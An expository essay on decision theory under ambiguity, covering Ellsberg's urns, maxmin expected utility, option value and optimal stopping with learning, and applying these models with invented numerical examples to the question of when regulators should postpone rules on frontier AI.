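# Ambiguity about AI Risk and the Decision to Postpone Regulation

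## What postponing a rule means when the odds are unknown

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments that regulate them must weigh benefits that are already partly visible against serious harms, such as help with a biological attack, for which nobody can give reliable odds. A regulator in this position can adopt a precautionary rule, a binding limit on a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. It can also let developers go ahead, or postpone the decision and introduce an information measure, which is spending or a legal duty that produces evidence, such as a testing institute or compulsory incident reports.

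Postponing the decision has drawbacks, even though it is often the modest choice. How serious they are depends on how much the tests can reveal and on what happens while they run. Decision theorists and economists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, mostly using examples about urns, forests and pollutants.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which numerical probabilities can describe, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The distinction seemed unnecessary once Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to infer probabilities from a person's bets. Someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin toss, for the same prize, must think rain is more likely than not, even without weather statistics. If all of a person's bets satisfy a few consistency conditions, known as Savage's axioms, an observer can infer the probability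 that person assigns to every event. Such a person is a Bayesian decision-maker, who holds a single probability for each event and updates it as evidence arrives.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described a case in which the inference fails. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and each ball is either red or black. Urn I holds the two colours in an unknown ratio, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn pays $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black.

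No single probability fits both preferences. Let p be the person's probability that Urn I yields a red ball. Preferring Urn II for red implies that p is below one half. Preferring Urn II for black implies that 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half. A small minority of people prefer the unknown urn for both colours, which also implies that p is both above and below one half.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking fellow theorists how they would bet and then asking them to reconsider any choices that conflicted with the axioms. Some, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, violated the axioms and stood by their choices after reflection. The pattern is therefore hard to dismiss as a mistake that careful people would correct.

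According to Ellsberg, the urns differ in the ambiguity of the information behind the odds, which depends on the information's amount, type and reliability, and on how far different sources agree. In later theory, ambiguity means uncertainty in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The set of priors is all the starting probabilities that a decision-maker cannot rule out. Ellsberg counted the results of research and development among the likely cases of ambiguity, and frontier AI fits his description well.

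He also observed that people who could first draw a small sample from Urn I, say one red ball and one black, were only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. He added that ambiguity can stay high even when information is plentiful, if its relevance is doubtful or the sources conflict. Both observations should worry a regulator who plans to gather information. Many conflicting AI test results may leave the range of credible odds about as wide as before.

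### Choosing by the worst credible odds

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the urn preferences a formal decision rule, the maxmin rule: choose the option whose expected result is best under the least favourable probability in the set. In symbols, the value of an option f is

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of priors, u measures how much the person values each outcome, and E_P is the average under the probability P. Suppose somebody cannot rule out any share of red balls in Urn I between 30 and 70 percent, and values money in proportion to its amount. A bet on red from Urn I is then worth $30 at worst, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on Urn II is worth $50. The preference for the known urn on both colours follows directly.

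Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of preference the rule describes. Their central condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who is indifferent between two options never considers a random mixture of them worse than either. The urn example makes this plausible. If someone tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn I, they have an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the ambiguity and the bet is worth $50 again.

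Under the maxmin rule, a person judges each option by its worst credible *odds*, which is much less extreme than judging it by its worst outcome. Every bet in the urn experiment has the same worst outcome, $0, so, as Ellsberg pointed out, a person who considered only the worst outcome would be indifferent among them.

Suppose an AI system is either dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous and no rule applies, it does damage of 180 in some unit. A rule would prevent all of the damage but cause a loss of 60 whether or not the system is dangerous. The rule is therefore the known-odds option, since its expected payoff does not depend on the unknown fact. If the probability of danger is p, the expected damage without a rule is 180p, so the rule is worth adopting when p exceeds one third. A Bayesian regulator who puts p at 0.3 expects damage of 54 and does not regulate. A regulator who can only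 place p between 0.2 and 0.6 expects damage between 36 and 108. Under the maxmin rule, this regulator compares the worst case, 108, with 60 and regulates.

Both regulators may have read the same studies. The obvious objection to the second regulator's approach is that one alarming estimate determines the decision if nobody can rule it out, however many reassuring estimates there are. The decision then depends heavily on who judges which odds are credible.

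So far the regulator has made a single, final choice. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) lets a person pay for evidence before betting on Ellsberg's urns, but the value of waiting is easier to see first without ambiguity.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists usually trace the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner can postpone the road and still build it later, but cannot undo felling the forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages take the irreversible step too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because they ignore option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is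 known. The OECD uses the environmental economists' term, quasi-option value, and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

A two-period version of the AI example can put a number on this. In it, a dangerous system does damage of 20 in the first period and 160 in the second, and p is one half. Tests during the first period reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. The rule costs 60 in whichever period the regulator adopts it, and the money cannot be recovered.

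A regulator that thinks the choice is now or never compares a cost of 60 with expected damage of 90, and adopts the rule. If it waits for the tests instead, it bears expected damage of 10 in the first period and pays the 60 only if the tests find danger, which comes to 30 on average. The total is 40, which is 20 less than adopting the rule now, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 20 for the tests.

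The saving comes entirely from the chance that the evidence will change the decision. If the tests revealed nothing, the regulator would bear the 10 and adopt the rule anyway, for a total of 70. The OECD therefore lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

The example assumes that money spent on the rule cannot be recovered and that the damage stops as soon as the rule arrives. Either assumption can be wrong. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that environmental rules impose sunk costs, such as the scrubbers a coal-burning utility has to install, and that these are a reason to wait until the need is clearer. Environmental damage can also be permanent, and avoiding it is a "sunk benefit" of acting at once. Standard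 cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it can err in either direction.

In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy with a sunk cost of $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and that figure changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent a year. Adopting the policy now would avert damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. The option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. Without uncertainty, it should act at $16. The example assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant decays each year. If none decayed, the damage would be harder to undo, and Pindyck's formula would lower the threshold from $32 to about $21.

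The volatility in this model is a known number, so Pindyck's result concerns risk. It does not show how a government should act when it cannot quantify the volatility or the trend.

For AI, the sunk costs of a rule include redesigned products, compliance staff and useful services that never reach the market. The clearest example of irreversible harm is harm that follows when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies. Lock-in is the point after which a harm or a rule cannot be undone at acceptable cost.

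Both forms of lock-in fit into the two-period example. Let q be the chance that a dangerous system's harm locks in during the first period, so that the later damage of 160 follows whatever the regulator does. Let r be the share of the rule's cost that society recovers if the tests, which continue under the rule, find the system harmless and the regulator repeals it. Waiting then costs 40 + 50q on average, and regulating at once costs 60 − 30r. Waiting is the better choice only when

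50q + 30r < 20.

If none of the rule's cost is recoverable, the regulator should wait as long as q is below 40 percent. If two thirds of the cost is recoverable, waiting has no advantage even when the harm can never lock in. A sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, can raise r, but how much it does so in practice is open to doubt. *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity* (Asano, 2008) treats adopted policies as permanent and gives the carbon tax as an example of a measure that is hard to abolish.

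### Postponing the rule and postponing the technology

Henry's planner waits for information by not building the road, which holds off the activity that might do the damage and leaves the forest as it is. Pindyck's government also waits for information, but it does so by not adopting the policy, so the emissions that might be doing the damage continue.

Arguments about AI contain the same ambiguity of language. A regulator that postpones a *rule* can still choose never to pay for it, while developers go on deploying the system. If the regulator instead postpones the *technology*, holding back its release until testing is finished, it can still choose never to be exposed to it but gives up its benefits in the meantime. Suppose those benefits are worth 15 in the first period, the hold works, and none of the rule's cost can be recovered. The choices then compare as follows.

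| Choice | What stays open | Cost if dangerous | Cost if harmless | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Postpone the rule, harm never locks in | Whether to pay for the rule | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Postpone the rule, harm always locks in | Nothing that helps | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Postpone the technology | Whether to release it, and under what rule | 75 | 15 | 45 |

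With these invented figures, delaying the technology is better than delaying the rule once the chance of lock-in exceeds 10 percent. The example shows why two people can both appeal to option value and reach opposite conclusions, if one fears that the rule will never be repealed and the other that the system can't be recalled. Both are right that an option is at stake. To settle the dispute, they would have to compare how hard each step is to reverse and what would be lost by delaying it. Delaying release is also a precautionary rule, and it preserves little option value if a developer in another country releases a similar system anyway.

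Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not treat gaps in the science "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. Asano reads the precautionary principle behind Principle 15 as acting on the worst-case scenario before the uncertainty resolves, and grounds it in the maxmin rule. Principle 15 itself is narrower, since it covers only cost-effective measures, and a regulator may not know whether a measure is cost-effective now. A government that waits because a decisive test is cheap and the harm is slow has a better argument than one that points only to the lack of proof.

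With AI, does ambiguity lead regulators to postpone precautionary rules while they pay for information, or do they postpone for other reasons, such as lobbying or a lack of votes? And when does the harm from delay outweigh the value of the information?

Theory gives no simple presumption that ambiguity favors either postponing a rule or adopting it now. In the two-period example, where none of the rule's cost can be recovered, a regulator certain that the odds of danger are even should wait as long as the chance of lock-in is below 40 percent. A maxmin regulator who knows only that the probability of danger is between 0.2 and 0.6 should wait only if that chance is below 20 percent. But if the odds of danger are even and the rule's cost is ambiguous, anywhere from 40 to 100, the maxmin regulator should wait whatever the chance of lock-in.

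## Theory: Ellsberg's urns with time to learn before choosing

The tests in the two-period example settled the question for certain, on a date known in advance. Evidence about an AI system usually arrives gradually and with noise, so a regulator has to decide when to stop gathering it and act. This is an optimal stopping problem. Epstein and Ji solved it for a person who faces Ellsberg's urns and follows the maxmin rule.

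Ambiguity has two opposing effects on the length of study, so its overall effect is hard to guess. It gives a person a reason to learn, because evidence can narrow the range of credible odds. But *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns* (Epstein and Ji, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, points out that ambiguity also limits how sharp a conclusion anyone can draw from a given signal. If this second effect is strong enough, a person might choose not to look at any evidence.

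### The urns, the signal and the price of waiting

The known urn again holds equal numbers of two colours, now red and blue. In the unknown urn, the share of red balls is ½ + θ, where θ is either α or −α. The person knows the size of the tilt, α, but not its direction. Their set of priors contains every probability of a red tilt between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures the ambiguity. At ε = 0, the person is a Bayesian who thinks the two tilts equally likely. At ε = 0.5, they cannot rule out any probability from 25 to 75 percent.

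A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. A bet on the known urn is worth ½. Under the maxmin rule, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth ½ − εα, so a person with no chance to learn bets on the known urn.

Before betting, the person can watch a signal. Its running total at time t is

Z_t = θt + σB_t.

The first term grows steadily in the direction of the true tilt. The second is noise, where B is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk whose value at time t has mean zero and variance t) and σ sets its size. With α = ¼ and σ = 1, the total after 16 units of time averages 4 in the direction of the tilt, but its standard deviation is also 4. Watching costs c per unit of time.

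The person applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. The logarithm of the odds on a red tilt rises by 2αZ_t/σ² for every prior. If the lowest prior is 25 percent, the highest is 75 percent, and Z reaches 10 in the case just described, the two probabilities become 98.0 and 99.8 percent. The odds still differ by a factor of nine, as they did at the start, but the difference hardly matters for the bet.

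The person chooses a stopping rule τ to maximise

min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[X_τ − cτ],

where X_τ is the maxmin value of the best bet available when they stop, and 𝒫 is a set of probability laws for the signal.

### How the person's plan stays consistent

The person may abandon their own plan if 𝒫 contains one law for each prior, which seems the natural choice. With α = ¼, σ = 1, c = 0.001 and ε = 0.9, the credible probabilities of a red tilt run from 5 to 95 percent. One plan is to watch until Z reaches 8 in either direction and then bet on the colour it favours. After costs, this plan yields about 0.71 on average whichever way the urn tilts, so it is worth about 0.71 under every prior in the set. No other plan has a better worst case.

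But when Z reaches 8, the probability of a red tilt is still only 74 percent under the least favourable prior in the set, so someone who judges by that figure would rather keep watching. The least favourable prior by then is different from the one that made stopping at 8 look right at the start.

Epstein and Ji avoid the conflict by having the person work back from later decisions to earlier ones, using the updated range of probabilities at each moment only to judge what the signal might do in the next instant. In effect, this enlarges 𝒫 to include laws that follow one prior after some observations and a different prior after others. A plan that is best against this larger set at the start remains best later, whatever the signal does, so the person carries it out.

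They defend this as a standard for how people ought to decide. They see little sense in recommending a criterion that leads people to make plans they will want to break, and then advising them to outmanoeuvre their future selves. They accept that people have good reason to plan again when something happens that they had not thought possible.

Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, note that combining Bayesian learning with consistent plans severely limits the set of probability laws. They study when to close a coal-fired power plant and assume that the owner commits to a plan at the outset. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, instead model the conflict between the decision-maker's earlier and later selves.

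### When to stop and when not to begin

The solution uses the function

l(r) = 2 log(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r),

which increases steadily as the probability r goes from 0 to 1 and equals zero at r = ½. Let r̂ be the probability at which

l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²).

If the ambiguity ε is at least 2r̂ − 1, the person bets on the known urn at once, without looking at the signal. This cutoff is higher when the tilt is larger, and lower when the evidence is more expensive or noisier.

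Below the cutoff, the person watches until Z reaches z̄ or −z̄, where

z̄ = (σ²/2α) [log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) + log(r̄/(1 − r̄))]

and r̄ is the solution of

l(r̄) + l((1 + ε)/2) = 4α³/(cσ²).

The number r̄ is the probability of having picked the right colour at the moment of stopping, under the least favourable prior.

The average wait is z̄²/σ² if the signal has no drift, and (z̄/θ) tanh(θz̄/σ²) if its drift is θ. It increases with ε all the way to the cutoff and then drops to zero. The option to learn, measured by how much it adds to the ½ available from the known urn, is worth

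(cσ²/4α²) [1/(r̄(1 − r̄)) − 4/((1 + ε)(1 − ε))].

The gain from being able to study falls as ε increases and reaches zero at the cutoff, so the person who studies longest benefits least from the opportunity.

Anyone who starts watching ends up betting on the unknown urn and never goes back to the known one, even after a long run of inconclusive evidence. This is because they are certain that the unknown urn is biased one way or the other by exactly α. Evidence near zero can therefore only be noise, and it leaves them in the same position as when they decided to start. Epstein and Ji conjecture that this would change if the person also thought the unknown urn might be balanced.

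### Expensive evidence and cheap evidence

In the paper's example, c = 0.01, σ = 1 and α = ⅛, which gives a cutoff of ε = 0.0488. A person whose credible probabilities run from 47.5 to 52.5 percent (ε = 0.05) refuses to look at the signal. At ε = 0.04 they do look, and the average wait is 0.61 if the signal has no drift.

Evidence in this example is barely worth gathering even without ambiguity, so the low cutoff is weak evidence that a trace of ambiguity is generally enough to end all study. A Bayesian with even odds would stop at about 55 percent confidence, and the option to learn is worth only 0.006 to them. At ε = 0.04 it is worth 0.001. Ambiguity below the cutoff also lengthens study very little. With no drift, the average wait rises from 0.607 at ε = 0 to 0.609 just below the cutoff.

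If the evidence costs a tenth as much and the tilt is twice as large (c = 0.001, σ = 1 and α = ¼), the same formulas give a cutoff of about 0.92. The waits below are averages when the signal drifts in the direction of the true tilt.

| Ambiguity (ε) | Credible probabilities of a red tilt | Average wait | Chance of betting on the right colour | Value of the option to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30.8 | 98.2% | 0.210 |
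| 0.5 | 25% to 75% | 39.5 | 99.3% | 0.186 |
| 0.9 | 5% to 95% | 50.8 | 99.8% | 0.047 |
| 0.95 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0 | Bets on the known urn | 0 |

Here the person refuses to study only when ambiguity is close to total. Below that level, ambiguity makes the person study longer. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.9, the average wait rises by 65 percent, while the value of the option falls by more than three quarters. For a regulator, it therefore matters a great deal how informative the available tests are and how much they cost. The model has a cutoff, but that does not show that real regulators are near it.

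The 2017 version of the paper finds that, without further assumptions, noisier evidence can make a person study for either more or less time before choosing. They need a longer record to reach the same confidence, but they have less to gain from continuing. A long evaluation period is therefore weak evidence that the evaluations are good.

### Why ambiguity makes the same evidence look less useful

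The person expects to learn something when Z moves far from zero, and the worst law in 𝒫 is the one that makes such a move least likely. It uses the prior that gives most weight to a blue tilt when Z is positive, and the prior that gives most weight to a red tilt when Z is negative. The person therefore fears that the next observations will cancel whatever the evidence starts to show. With ε = 0.9 and α = ¼, they expect a drift of −0.225 when Z is just above zero and +0.225 when it is just below.

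The more ambiguous the unknown urn is, the further Z also has to move before the person would bet on the unknown urn rather than the known one. A short period of study then cannot change the decision, so only a long one is worthwhile, and beyond the cutoff even a long one is not.

No actual urn could produce the signal the person fears, because a tilted urn always pushes Z in the same direction, upwards if it is tilted towards red and downwards if towards blue. The fear comes from the switching between priors that Epstein and Ji allow in order to keep plans consistent. This is the most serious reason to doubt that a regulator should imitate their decision-maker. At ε = 0.95 the person takes the known urn and gets 0.50, although the plan of watching until Z reaches 8 is worth 0.71 under every prior in the set. They reject that plan because they would not stick to it.

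Unlike the person in the model, a legislature can, at least in principle, write into law how much evidence will trigger a rule and how much will end the inquiry. A later legislature can repeal the trigger, but if the commitment holds, much of the case for refusing to study disappears.

### Robustness and the value of waiting

In the urn model, when the known urn is available, each increase in ambiguity lowers the value of the option to learn. This is a counterexample to the common assumption that robustness, meaning a preference for choices that hold up under every credible prior, always raises the value of waiting for information.

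This result depends on the known urn, so it does not hold in general. Without that urn, the person must eventually bet on a colour from the unknown one. Betting at once is then worth ½ − εα, which falls as ambiguity grows. In the case with cheap evidence, the gain from being able to study first is 0.210 at ε = 0, 0.311 at ε = 0.5 and 0.272 at ε = 0.9. Moderate ambiguity now makes study more valuable because it reduces the value of betting at once more than the value of studying first.

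Ambiguity reduces the value of slow, noisy evidence, because there is time for the feared reversals to happen, but it doesn't reduce the value of an instant, decisive test. If such a test revealed the tilt for certain, the person could always win with probability ½ + α. With the known urn available, the test is worth α however large ε is.

Anderson (2012) found a similar split in problems where people repeatedly try options of unknown quality. People who dislike ambiguity appear to undervalue what they learn by experimenting, yet they are willing to pay more than others to be told an option's true average quality. A regulator that is reluctant to run small trials may therefore still value information.

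*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, for one structure of ambiguity, a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one to a decision-maker who judges by the worst credible case after seeing the data. This is compatible with Epstein and Ji's result because it compares experiments under the same ambiguity, while they increase the ambiguity and keep the experiment the same.

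All of this assumes the maxmin rule. Mazzon and Tankov use a milder rule, which gives extra weight to bad scenarios without basing the decision on the worst one alone. They think worst-case reasoning may suit catastrophic climate risks but find it harder to justify for ordinary investments, where it can mean passing up good opportunities. The milder rule can't simply be substituted into the urn model because, as the 2017 version of the paper explains, the aversion to ambiguity in its standard consistent form disappears when evidence arrives continuously, as it does here.

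### Testing two hypotheses

Epstein and Ji apply the same method to a classical problem in statistics. An analyst watches a signal and must accept one of two hypotheses: that its drift is zero, or that it is some positive number *β*. Neither option has known odds. The analyst loses *a* by wrongly accepting zero and *b* by wrongly accepting *β*.

A Bayesian analyst stops learning when the probability of β rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. An analyst who follows the maxmin rule accepts β only when the lowest probability in the updated range rises above the upper threshold, and accepts zero only when the highest falls below the lower one. However, Epstein and Ji prove that if wrongly accepting β and wrongly accepting zero are equally bad, the maxmin analyst's thresholds are less demanding than the Bayesian's.

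When evidence is cheap and the known urn is unavailable, choosing a colour is a test of two hypotheses with equal error costs. A Bayesian stops at 98.2 percent confidence. At ε = 0.9, the robust analyst stops when confidence under the least favourable prior reaches 96.9 percent, at Z = 12.7. Every Bayesian in the range would be ready to stop only once Z reached 13.9.

This bears on the common practice of handling disagreement among experts by repeating an analysis with each expert's prior to see whether the recommendation changes. Epstein and Ji conclude that the robust analyst should stop and take a particular action if every Bayesian with a prior in the set would do so, but that stopping may be optimal even when all of them would go on studying.

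In the paper's numerical example with ε = 0.05, the robust person bets on the known urn immediately, even though every Bayesian with a prior between 47.5 and 52.5 percent would watch the signal. This result depends on the known urn. In the test with equal error costs and only two actions, Epstein and Ji's formulas never produce such a case, because by the time the robust analyst stops, the Bayesian whose prior most favours the accepted hypothesis has always stopped already. So when there is no known-odds option, the practical lesson is weaker, namely that a robust analyst need not wait until the most doubtful Bayesian would stop.

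### How a prior leaning can restore study

So far the person at the urns has had no reason to favour red over blue. Epstein and Ji's most general theorem drops this assumption and shows that ambiguity discourages learning most when it is balanced in this way. Someone who leans towards one action may choose to learn despite ambiguity that would deter a person with no such leaning.

In the example with c = 0.01 and α = ⅛, r̂ is 52.4 percent. A person whose credible probabilities of a red tilt run from 40 to 60 percent takes the known urn at once. A person with an equally wide range, from 50 to 70 percent, studies first. In the worst case, a bet on red is exactly as good for them as the known urn, so even a little evidence can be enough to choose between the two. They bet on red if the lowest probability rises to 52.4 percent and take the known urn if it falls to 47.6 percent. A person with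 a range from 60 to 80 percent bets on red without studying, because their lowest probability is already above 52.4 percent.

Study is therefore most useful to a person who already considers one uncertain action close in value to the known-odds option. A regulator with a very wide range of credible odds might still gain from a short inquiry if nearly all of its experts lean the same way. The inquiry would only have to show whether the favoured action is better than the safe alternative, which is a narrower task than measuring the risk.

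### Which AI policy is the known-odds option?

To apply the model to AI, let Z be the accumulated results of tests and incident reports, σ the noise in them, c the cost of another month of study, and ε the width of the range of odds that the regulator cannot rule out. In the urn problem, α determines both how strongly the evidence points to the truth and how much the person gains by acting on it. With AI, the two need not rise together, since a very serious danger may show up only faintly in a test. Epstein and Ji's general version keeps the payoffs and the strength of the signal separate, so it fits AI better than the urns do.

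The most important step is deciding which policy is the known-odds option. The table shows two possibilities, with invented policies.

| Part of the model | A precautionary rule has the known odds | Having no rule has the known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact (θ) | Whether a system is dangerous or harmless | Whether misuse or malfunction is the main danger |
| The two uncertain actions | Unrestricted release, or a complete ban | A rule designed for misuse, or a rule designed for malfunction |
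| Known-odds option | A licensing rule with the same net payoff either way | Leaving the law as it is |
| Signal (Z) | Evidence on whether the system does harm | Evidence on how the harm comes about |
| Moderate, balanced ambiguity | Study for longer, then release or ban | Study for longer, then adopt one of the two rules |
| Large, balanced ambiguity | Adopt the licensing rule at once | Leave the law alone and commission no study |

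The two columns use the same mathematics, yet large ambiguity leads to immediate regulation in one and to inaction in the other. The regulator does not postpone the rule while paying for information in either case. It does so when ambiguity is moderate, or when it already leans one way.

The second column needs the strong assumption that inaction has known odds. If nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, the ambiguity is about the consequences of having no rule. Inaction has known odds only if the unknown fact is something else, such as which rule would work, and does not affect the harm from having no rule. An agency might also treat inaction as the safe choice because it is held responsible for the costs of its own rules but not for the harm it fails to prevent. The model would then predict the agency's behaviour without justifying it.

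The option with known odds must also have a high enough payoff. If its payoff is too low compared with those of the uncertain actions, it no longer affects the decision, and a regulator with no initial leaning always does some study. A licensing rule that destroyed most of the benefits of AI would not be attractive under large ambiguity merely because its effects were predictable.

In some cases a regulator has only one uncertain option, such as allowing a new kind of system, and can learn about it only by trying it. This is closer to the model in Pourbabaee's (2021) *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, where a person chooses between one option with known returns and one with ambiguous returns. The more averse to ambiguity the person is, the more optimistic they have to be before they explore the ambiguous option. In AI regulation, ambiguity aversion could therefore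 discourage the trial release of a system, or the trial of an untested rule if the status quo counts as the known option. In both cases the regulator would miss evidence that would reduce the ambiguity.

### What waiting costs outside the model

In Epstein and Ji's model, learning has a constant cost per unit of time, c, which the decision-maker knows in advance. For a regulator that postpones a rule, the cost of waiting includes the harm done in the meantime. That harm may grow as more people use the system, and it depends on what the regulator is trying to learn, so the cost is ambiguous too. Even a known increase makes a large difference. If c is 0.01 instead of 0.001 in the low-cost case, the cutoff falls from about 0.92 to about 0.36, and a regulator whose credible odds run from 30 to 70 percent no longer studies at all.

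The model also assumes that after waiting 50 units of time, the person can still bet on any urn on the same terms as at the start. This assumption fails if there is lock-in. Even the known-odds option can disappear if a licensing rule that would have worked before release can't be enforced afterwards.

Finally, nobody in the model controls the signal. The person knows how it relates to the tilt and how noisy it is, which Epstein and Ji describe as the situation most favourable for learning. An AI developer usually knows more about its system than the regulator does, and may choose which tests to run and which results to disclose. A reassuring report could mean that the system is safe, or that the developer left out the worrying results. The regulator may be unable to tell which from further reports by the same developer, however long it waits.

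## Theory: when ambiguity speeds up a decision and when it slows it

In Epstein and Ji's urn problem, balanced ambiguity lengthens study up to a cutoff and ends it beyond that point. Economists applying the maxmin rule to other timing problems have found that ambiguity makes people act sooner, act later, or stop at random. Most of these results can be reconciled by identifying whether the payoff from waiting or the payoff from acting is ambiguous.

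### Ambiguity about waiting and ambiguity about acting

Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, study a person who can stop and take a payoff, or continue for another period and then face the same choice. Under the maxmin rule, the person stops when

worst expected payoff from stopping ≥ payoff this period from continuing + β × worst expected value of the choice next period,

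where β is the weight they put on next period's money. Wider ambiguity about a payoff can only lower its worst expected value. Ambiguity about the future therefore favours stopping, and ambiguity about what stopping will bring favours continuing.

In an example from a 2004 version of the paper, Miao and Wang consider an investor who can buy a project for 145. The project is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. The investor values next period's money at a fifth of today's. If the value rises to 150 in the first period, buying then yields a profit of 5. Waiting yields 80 if the value rises again, to 225, and nothing if it falls. With even odds, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the investor cannot rule out a one-in-four chance of a rise, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, so they buy without waiting.

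This investor behaves exactly like a Bayesian who puts the chance of a rise at one in four. In a simple case like this, ambiguity affects the timing only by determining which estimate the investor uses.

Closing a firm shows the opposite effect, because the owner may not know what the business will fetch. Suppose annual revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and running the firm costs 50 a year. The owner expects to sell it for 100, though the price could be anywhere from 0 to 200, and β is 0.9. In Miao and Wang's version of the problem, an owner who faces ambiguity gives a weight of 1 − ε to the best estimate of future revenue and a weight of ε to the worst possible revenue. The owner sells when revenue falls below x*, which solves

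(1 − β)S = x* − 50 + β(1 − ε) E[max(x − x*, 0)],

where S is the worst expected sale price. The last term is the option value of staying open. The table gives x* for these invented figures.

| Weight on the worst revenue | Weight on the worst sale price | Owner sells when revenue falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 55.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 37.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.2 |

Ambiguity about future revenue makes the owner sell sooner, while ambiguity about the sale price makes them wait through worse years before selling. When both are equally ambiguous, the two effects nearly cancel out.

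A single unknown can also affect both the payoff from acting and the payoff from waiting. An investor who buys a stream of uncertain profits faces the same ambiguity before and after the purchase. In Miao and Wang's investment example, this ambiguity lowers the value of owning the project more than the value of waiting, so the investor buys later. This reconciles two earlier results by economists Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, who found that ambiguity makes job seekers accept offers sooner but makes firms postpone irreversible investment.

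In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack examined when executives exercised the stock options they received as pay, using separate estimates of the volatility and the ambiguity of the share price. Higher volatility led executives to hold their options longer, while higher ambiguity made them more likely to exercise early. This is some evidence for Miao and Wang's prediction that ambiguity speeds up a decision when the payoff from acting is known, because an executive can see what the shares are worth on the day of exercise. But executives are deciding about their own wealth, and a regulator rarely knows the payoff from acting so precisely.

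A regulator's payoff from waiting depends partly on the harm an unregulated system may do, and the payoff from acting depends on what a rule will cost and whether it will work. In the two-period AI example, ambiguity about the danger made a maxmin regulator less willing to wait, while ambiguity about the rule's cost made the regulator more willing to wait.

### Damage that may grow faster than expected

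Asano applies the maxmin rule to the timing of environmental policy and finds that ambiguity hastens adoption. A pollutant does damage of X per ton each year, and X changes according to

dX = (α − σθ)X dt + σX dB.

Here α is the best estimate of the growth rate of damage, σ is its volatility, and B is again a Brownian motion. The government cannot rule out any value of θ between −κ and κ, so the growth rate could be anything from α − σκ to α + σκ, and κ measures the ambiguity. Since the government bears the damage, its worst case is the fastest growth, a = α + σκ.

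A policy with a sunk cost of I would end emissions of E₀ tons a year for good. A share β of emissions stays in the environment, where it decays at rate δ, and the discount rate is r, which must exceed a. In the worst case, the damage from continuing to emit forever has a present value of GX, where

G = βE₀ / [(r − a)(r + δ − a)].

The option to adopt the policy later is worth AX^γ for some constant A, where γ is the positive solution of

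½σ²γ(γ − 1) + aγ − r = 0.

At the threshold X*, the option must be worth exactly what the government would gain by adopting, so AX*^γ = GX* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope, since otherwise a slightly different threshold would be better, and this gives γAX*^(γ−1) = G. Solving the two equations gives Asano's threshold:

X* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × I(r − α − σκ)(r + δ − α − σκ) / (βE₀).

An increase in κ makes the damage from continued emissions larger in the worst case, which lowers the threshold. But it also lowers γ towards 1, which raises the multiple γ/(γ − 1) and so the threshold, because the option to adopt later is more valuable when damage grows faster. Asano proves that the first effect is larger when the pollutant never decays, and states a condition under which it is also larger when the pollutant decays. The algebra in the proof shows that this condition holds at every decay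 rate.

With no ambiguity, the formula is the same as Pindyck's, and his example gives a threshold of $32 a ton. If the government cannot rule out any growth rate between −1 and 1 percent a year, the threshold falls to about $25. With a range from −2 to 2 percent, it falls to about $18. Damage in the example is currently $20 a ton, so a government facing the wider range adopts the policy at once, though it would have waited under known odds.

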